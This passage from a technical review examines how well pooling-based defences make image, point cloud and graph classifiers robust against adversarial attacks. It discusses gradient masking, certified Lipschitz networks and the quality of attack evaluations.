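This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' 13.6%, because the two figures are for different models. Fort calls his result preliminary and does not give the number of images or attack steps, and a better attack could lower it. If the result holds, the stronger model is somewhat more robust than the demonstration version. Its accuracy under attack would still be far below the 46% to 51% that the original paper reported on CIFAR-100 for networks with CrossMax, and about half the 42.7% of the best leaderboard entry that paper cited.

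AutoAttack barely revealed the weakness that Fort described. The demonstration version kept 47.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100, almost the same as the 48.2% reported for three combined networks without adversarial training. Either the two systems were about equally robust, or their scores mostly reflected resistance to AutoAttack specifically, not to attacks in general.

One independent reproduction has appeared since, in Jabary's (2025) master's thesis at ETH Zürich and TU Wien, *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*. Jabary rebuilt the defence, then switched to the official code when it became available. He tested it on CIFAR-10 with one-step attacks and PGD, aiming some attacks at the combined prediction and others at individual layers.

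Jabary found that attacks on the combined prediction were generally ineffective, but PGD attacks on the final or intermediate layers brought accuracy close to zero in models without adversarial training. This pattern fits gradient masking by CrossMax, because attacking the complete model should be the most effective way to fool it. The evidence would be stronger if the thesis distinguished more clearly between the accuracy of the combined prediction and that of the attacked layer.

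Jabary trained a second set of models with noise, shuffled resolutions and some one-step adversarial examples. They fared much better than the first, losing only a little accuracy under PGD. He didn't attack a copy that used the mean instead of CrossMax, so the small drop could reflect real robustness, masking or both. He concluded that the architecture cannot replace adversarial training, though the prospect that it could was the most attractive part of the original claim.

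The exact value of k seems to matter little. The difference between k = 2 and k = 3 is one to two percentage points, according to the reproduction's model card on Hugging Face. Nobody seems to have published an independent attack on the 54-layer version, so Fort's figure of over 20% is the only one for it.

### Do people see the change too?

Fort also objects to what is counted as a successful attack. He argues that attacks on his defence often change what the picture shows, even when the perturbation stays within 8/255, because they alter features that people also use. If a perturbed picture of a house really looks like a road, a classifier that labels it "road" has not made an error in any useful sense.

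His evidence comes from a lecture at EPFL, a Swiss university, in November 2024. He showed the audience two attacked CIFAR-100 images, one of a house and one of the sea, with a short list of classes to choose from. Most people chose road for the house and mountain for the sea, as the model had.

Two images are too few to estimate how often this happens, especially when they are a lecturer's examples. CIFAR images are also only 32 pixels wide, and some are hard to recognise before anyone alters them. People are more likely to agree with the model when they choose from a short list that includes the attacker's target. A proper test would show people a random sample of successful attacks mixed with the unaltered originals, without telling them which is which, and compare the error rates.

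The idea is plausible. Jabary cites experiments in which small adversarial perturbations caused people to make errors when they saw the images only briefly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan mention the same research and note that the effect appeared only with very short viewing times. This effect is weaker than Fort's claim, which concerns people who have time to look.

To bring accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 13.6% back up to the original 47.9%, people would also have to see a different class in about 34 of the 100 attacked images. And if changes of 8/255 do alter what people see, the scores of every other classifier tested at that bound need the same correction, so the defence would not necessarily improve relative to them.

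## When non-differentiable pooling gives real robustness

A network can consist almost entirely of maxima and sorting steps and still be provably robust. The proof bounds how much each class score can change when the pixels change, so it doesn't depend on the gradient or on the success of any attack. Other pooling designs have no such proof, and the evidence for them ranges from a single one-step attack to a fairly thorough set of tests.

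### From a margin to a certificate

Suppose that whenever no pixel value changes by more than δ, no class score changes by more than δ either. Let m be the margin, the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest score. An attacker with perturbation bound ε can lower the correct score by at most ε and raise any other score by at most ε. The remaining gap is at least

m − 2ε,

so the decision cannot change if m is greater than 2ε. An image with a margin of 0.08 is safe against every change smaller than 0.04, which is above 8/255 (about 0.031). At 8/255, every correctly classified image with a margin above 16/255, or about 0.063, has a certificate. Checking this takes one run of the network and one subtraction.

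If each score can change by at most K times as much as the pixels, a margin of m guarantees safety up to a radius of m/(2K). For ordinary networks, the provable bounds on K are usually too large to be useful. With K = 1,000, a margin of 10 guarantees safety only up to a radius of 0.005. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't help, because m and K grow by the same factor.

Unlike K-winners-take-all, whose output can jump after an arbitrarily small change in its input, the combining step of CrossMax has a finite Lipschitz constant. If no layer's logits change by more than δ, subtracting each layer's largest logit gives values that change by at most 2δ. The final score is the difference between two order statistics of those values, so it changes by at most 4δ. CrossMax's weakness therefore comes from the underlying networks, whose logits can change greatly when the input changes by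 at most 8/255.

### Networks built from maxima and sorting

If every unit in a network satisfies the limit, so does the whole network, because each layer's output changes by no more than its input does. Maxima and sorted values satisfy it, by the bound on order statistics. A weighted sum satisfies it only if the absolute values of its weights add up to at most 1, which is rarely true of an ordinary trained layer.

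Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, proposed GroupSort for networks with constrained weights. It divides a layer's values into small groups and sorts each group. They showed that constrained networks using ReLU, which discards negative values, cannot represent even some simple functions, such as the absolute value. Sorting keeps every value, and its derivative only reorders the gradient, so the gradient reaches every input.

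Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021) replaced weighted sums altogether in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*. Each of their units measures the largest distance between its inputs and a set of learned values w:

u(x) = max |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b.

With inputs 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5 and learned values 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, the distances are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. The largest is 0.4, so u is 0.4 + b. If each input changes by at most δ, each distance changes by at most δ, and so does the largest distance. This bound holds without any constraint on the learned values.

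The gradient of such a unit is extremely sparse. In the example, the derivative is −1 for the first input and 0 for the other two. In a network made only of these units, the gradient of a class score follows a single path back to one pixel value (except at ties), so on CIFAR-10 the other 3,071 derivatives are zero. This is good reason to suspect gradient masking, and PGD might well miss adversarial examples outside the certified radius, but every certificate would still hold. The sparse gradient also makes training difficult, so the designers trained with an L_p norm in place of the maximum and gradually raised p.

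SortNet, from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), generalises this unit. It sorts the distances from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum, with weights whose absolute values total at most 1. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 give back the largest distance. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the distances above give 0.28 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.35. Each sorted distance changes by at most δ, so the weighted sum does too.

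On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the 2021 distance network had certificates for 33.30% of test images. Better training raised this to 40.06% in 2022, and SortNet reached 40.39% the same year. Newer methods may have passed that figure. Both 2022 networks classified about 54% to 55% of unaltered images correctly and kept about 42% accuracy under PGD, so their true robust accuracy is known to within about two percentage points.

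Obtaining these guarantees greatly reduces accuracy. The top-ranked network on RobustBench, with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, is probably much more robust than SortNet, though nobody can prove it.

### Sorting the features of a point cloud

A point cloud is a set of points in three-dimensional space, such as the output of a laser scanner. The points have no natural order, so a classifier computes features for each point and then pools each feature over all the points, often 1,024 of them. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (Sun, Koenig and colleagues, 2020) compares pooling methods in adversarially trained networks, using computer models of objects in 40 classes.

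FSPool sorts each feature's values and gives each rank its own learned weight. Sun and colleagues' method, DeepSym, passes the sorted values through a small neural network, and both methods are continuous. The main test used 200 steps of PGD, with each coordinate allowed to move by up to 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. PointNet, a standard network, had 16.1% accuracy with max pooling, 7.5% with a median, 29.8% with FSPool and 33.6% with DeepSym. When Sun and colleagues trained against 20-step attacks instead of seven-step ones, DeepSym reached 47.0% and max pooling 18.5%.

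In a test of different attack lengths, accuracy with median pooling kept falling even after 1,000 steps, while accuracy with the other methods usually levelled off by about 200. This test compares point cloud networks that differ only in their pooling under long attacks, a comparison that seems to be missing for image classifiers. In a network without adversarial training, median pooling also slowed the rise in loss during the attack. A seven-step attack during training would therefore have found only weak adversarial examples, which may explain why median pooling did so badly in the main test.

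The other attacks ranked the pooling methods quite differently:

| Pooling | One step | 200 small steps | 200 small steps with momentum | Queries only (SPSA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 77.6% | 23.3% | 14.5% | 71.1% |
| Maximum | 72.8% | 24.3% | 23.5% | 69.2% |
| Sum | 44.4% | 33.5% | 37.5% | 65.3% |
| FSPool | 61.3% | 45.4% | 48.0% | 72.8% |
| DeepSym | 61.4% | 52.5% | 55.4% | 72.4% |

The median looks best and the sum worst under the one-step attack, but the median does worst under the attack with 200 steps and momentum. Even the 200-step attacks in this table are weak, because they start at the original object and each step is only 1/200 of the bound. A coordinate can therefore reach the bound only if every step moves it in the same direction. The main PGD test used steps 20 times larger.

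Sun and colleagues took the weaker results of the query-only attacks as evidence against gradient masking. However, each attack had only 2,000 queries and used 32 random samples per gradient estimate. A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, so such an estimate would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the true gradient. The median network also passes this check, even though its gradient clearly slows the attack down, so we can learn little about DeepSym from it.

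DeepSym's lead over max pooling is probably real. It persisted in the step test, and any gradient masking by the max operation would have made max pooling look more robust. The 47.0% is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A smooth backward pass through the sorting step, many restarts and planted adversarial examples would be good further tests.

The same paper includes a defence, DUP-Net, whose selection step gave false robustness. Before classification, DUP-Net removes outlying points and then fills in new ones. It kept 84.5% accuracy under an attack computed on the classifier alone. When Sun and colleagues let the gradient pass through the points the filter currently kept, accuracy fell to zero.

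### Adding up ranks

*REGroup* (Tiwari, Madan and colleagues, 2020) combines predictions from the last five layers of an ordinary ImageNet network. It ranks all 1,000 classes twice per layer by comparing the layer's values with typical values for each class, once using the positive values and once using the negative ones. A Borda count combines the ten rankings by giving each class one point for every class below it in each ranking and choosing the class with the most points.

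The total has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, because small changes to an image leave the ranks unchanged. The designers tested REGroup with PGD, DeepFool and several other gradient attacks, and with attacks that need no gradient. How much those tests reveal about robustness depends on whether the attacks targeted the vote. An attack computed on the network's usual output is only a transfer attack on REGroup, even if it runs for thousands of steps. An evaluator could attack the vote itself by replacing each rank with the underlying measure of how well the class fits, which changes continuously.

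A single ranking can decide the result of a Borda count, even though Tiwari and colleagues describe Borda counts as robust to various kinds of manipulation. Suppose nine rankings put class A first and class B second, while the tenth puts B first and A eleventh. A gets 9 · 999 + 989 = 9,980 points and B gets 9 · 998 + 999 = 9,981, so B wins although nine of the ten rankings prefer A. CrossMax was designed to prevent one predictor from having this much influence.

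### A transformer and a one-step attack

*Pool Me Wisely*, the transformer study from October 2025, used only a one-step attack, and its results for sum pooling suggest that even this attack failed. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was 10.92% at perturbation limits of both 3/255 and 8/255. On CIFAR-100, it was 20.67% at the smaller limit and 20.68% at the larger one. With the network's usual pooling, which reads out a single summary token, the success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 18.56% at the smaller limit to 29.38% at the larger one.

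A zero gradient would explain why the success rate stays the same when the bound nearly triples, since the attack would then leave every image unchanged. The success rates are also close to the error rates that *Pool Me Wisely* reports for sum pooling on unaltered images, which are 8% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 21% to 24% on CIFAR-100, depending on network size. If the success rate includes images that the network already got wrong, the attack may have caused almost no new errors.

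Large logits could be the cause of the low success rate, as in the ballot readers. A sum over many tokens is much larger than their average, so the probabilities may round to exactly 0 and 1. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss would test this in a few minutes. Until someone runs that test, the low success rate is no evidence that sum pooling makes a transformer more robust.

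### Pooling in graph networks

*Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling* (Ennadir, Abbahaddou et al., 2025) studies networks that classify whole graphs, such as molecules or social networks. Its method, RS-Pool, puts all the nodes' features in a matrix and pools them into the matrix's dominant singular vector, roughly the direction that the nodes' features most share. The attacker could change up to 30% of a graph's edges. One attack, which the paper calls PGD, changes the edges with the largest gradients, but the paper doesn't give its step count. Two others, a random search and a genetic algorithm, don't need gradients.

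These are the accuracies for a dataset of molecules (NCI1) and one of enzymes (ENZYMES):

| Dataset and pooling | PGD | Random search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1, average | 14.1% | 20.6% | 19.7% |
| NCI1, maximum | 19.7% | 9.6% | 9.3% |
| NCI1, RS-Pool | 26.3% | 27.2% | 26.9% |
| ENZYMES, average | 3.3% | 8.3% | 7.2% |
| ENZYMES, maximum | 9.8% | 2.2% | 6.1% |
| ENZYMES, RS-Pool | 11.9% | 11.7% | 9.9% |

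With average pooling, the gradient attack is the strongest, as expected. With max pooling, random search lowers accuracy further than PGD on both datasets, so on NCI1 the accuracy under PGD overstates robustness by at least ten points. An evaluator using PGD alone would have concluded that max pooling was more robust than average pooling, but it is less robust when judged by the lowest accuracy under any attack. On several other datasets, however, PGD was the strongest attack on max pooling. The attack itself may be part of the problem, because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to an edge's weight, while the attacker has to add or remove the whole edge.

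RS-Pool does well against all three attacks, which is better evidence of robustness than a high score under PGD alone. Its largest lead was on D&D, a set of protein graphs, where it beat the next best method by 13.8 points under PGD (30.4% against 16.6%) but by only 2.3 points under random search. That lead needs more caution because it could reflect real robustness or a gradient that is less useful to the attack. The published algorithm starts from a random vector and refines it only twice in the main experiments, so randomness might also interfere with the attack. Fixing the starting vector would remove that possibility.

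Ennadir and colleagues also prove limits on how much the pooled output changes, but these are not certificates because they define robustness by the average change over all permitted perturbations. An average can be small even if a few perturbations cause errors. The proof for feature changes limits the effect of each perturbation as an intermediate step, so it could lead to certificates if someone extended it through the final classifier and compared the result with each graph's margin. The main experiments change edges, which that proof doesn't cover.

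One of the paper's bounds is that RS-Pool's output can never move by more than 2τ, where τ is the length to which the method scales its output vector. Any two vectors of length τ are at most 2τ apart, so this bound follows from the scaling alone. Reducing τ tightens the bound but also shrinks the differences between classes, so it doesn't necessarily make the classifier more robust.

### A dictionary layer with stronger tests

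*Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (Hou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the convolutions in a ResNet with layers that describe their input as a sum of a few learned patterns. Earlier versions of these layers chose the patterns by minimising the squared error of the description. The new version also counts the absolute error, which gives less weight to a few large errors. The same principle makes a median less sensitive to outliers than an average, though these layers don't do pooling.

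Resistance to random noise is weak evidence of adversarial robustness. The earlier version resisted noise better than an ordinary network, but without adversarial training its accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was at most 0.13%.

The new layer has features that could mask gradients. It sets small values to zero, where their derivative vanishes. It also rescales each error r to

r / (2(|r| + 0.001)),

which rises from −0.45 to 0.45 as r goes from −0.01 to 0.01. The derivative is 500 at r = 0 but only about 0.05 at r = 0.1. The function is continuous, but over an ordinary attack step it can behave almost like a jump.

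Hou and colleagues combined the layer with four forms of adversarial training, one of them (TRADES) in two settings, and tested the networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Training method | PGD, original | PGD, new layer | AutoAttack, original | AutoAttack, new layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD training | 44.35% | 53.22% | 42.14% | 52.90% |
| TRADES, setting 2.0 | 48.32% | 49.32% | 36.40% | 47.20% |
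| TRADES, setting 0.2 | 32.63% | 33.61% | 19.00% | 28.10% |
| HAT | 56.29% | 62.48% | 53.16% | 59.07% |
| PORT | 58.62% | 59.00% | 55.14% | 56.30% |

Hou and colleagues don't state the number of PGD steps for their main results, but the gains under AutoAttack are similar to those under PGD or larger. Attacks transferred from other networks did less damage than direct attacks, as is normal. Hou and colleagues also list a gradient-free attack and a BPDA attack among their checks, and conclude that the structure reliably improves robustness under strong adaptive attacks.

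The size of the benefit is less certain. Under AutoAttack, the gain is 10.8 points over standard training but only 1.2 over PORT, the strongest of the original networks. Part of the larger gain arises because the baseline became less robust late in training. If we judge each network at its best point instead of over its last few epochs, the gain under PGD falls from 10.0 to 7.7 points.

They also report certificates from randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. These certificates apply to the voting classifier, not to the network in the table. With the usual Gaussian noise, they also limit the Euclidean length of a change rather than the change to each pixel, so they don't set a lower limit on the accuracies above.

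### Attacks that fail for different reasons

Without a proof, confidence in a model's robustness has to come from attacks that would fail for different reasons. Combining one-step attacks with PGD is not enough, because a zero gradient defeats both. If query attacks, BPDA and transfer attacks also fail on roughly the same images, a single hidden flaw is unlikely to explain the apparent robustness.

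The number of attacks matters less than these differences, as AutoAttack's failure against CrossMax showed. Among the designs without a proof, the dictionary layer has the broadest set of tests, and DeepSym's accuracy levels off in its step test. SortNet needs no such tests for the images it certifies, because the margin rules out any successful attack within the bound.
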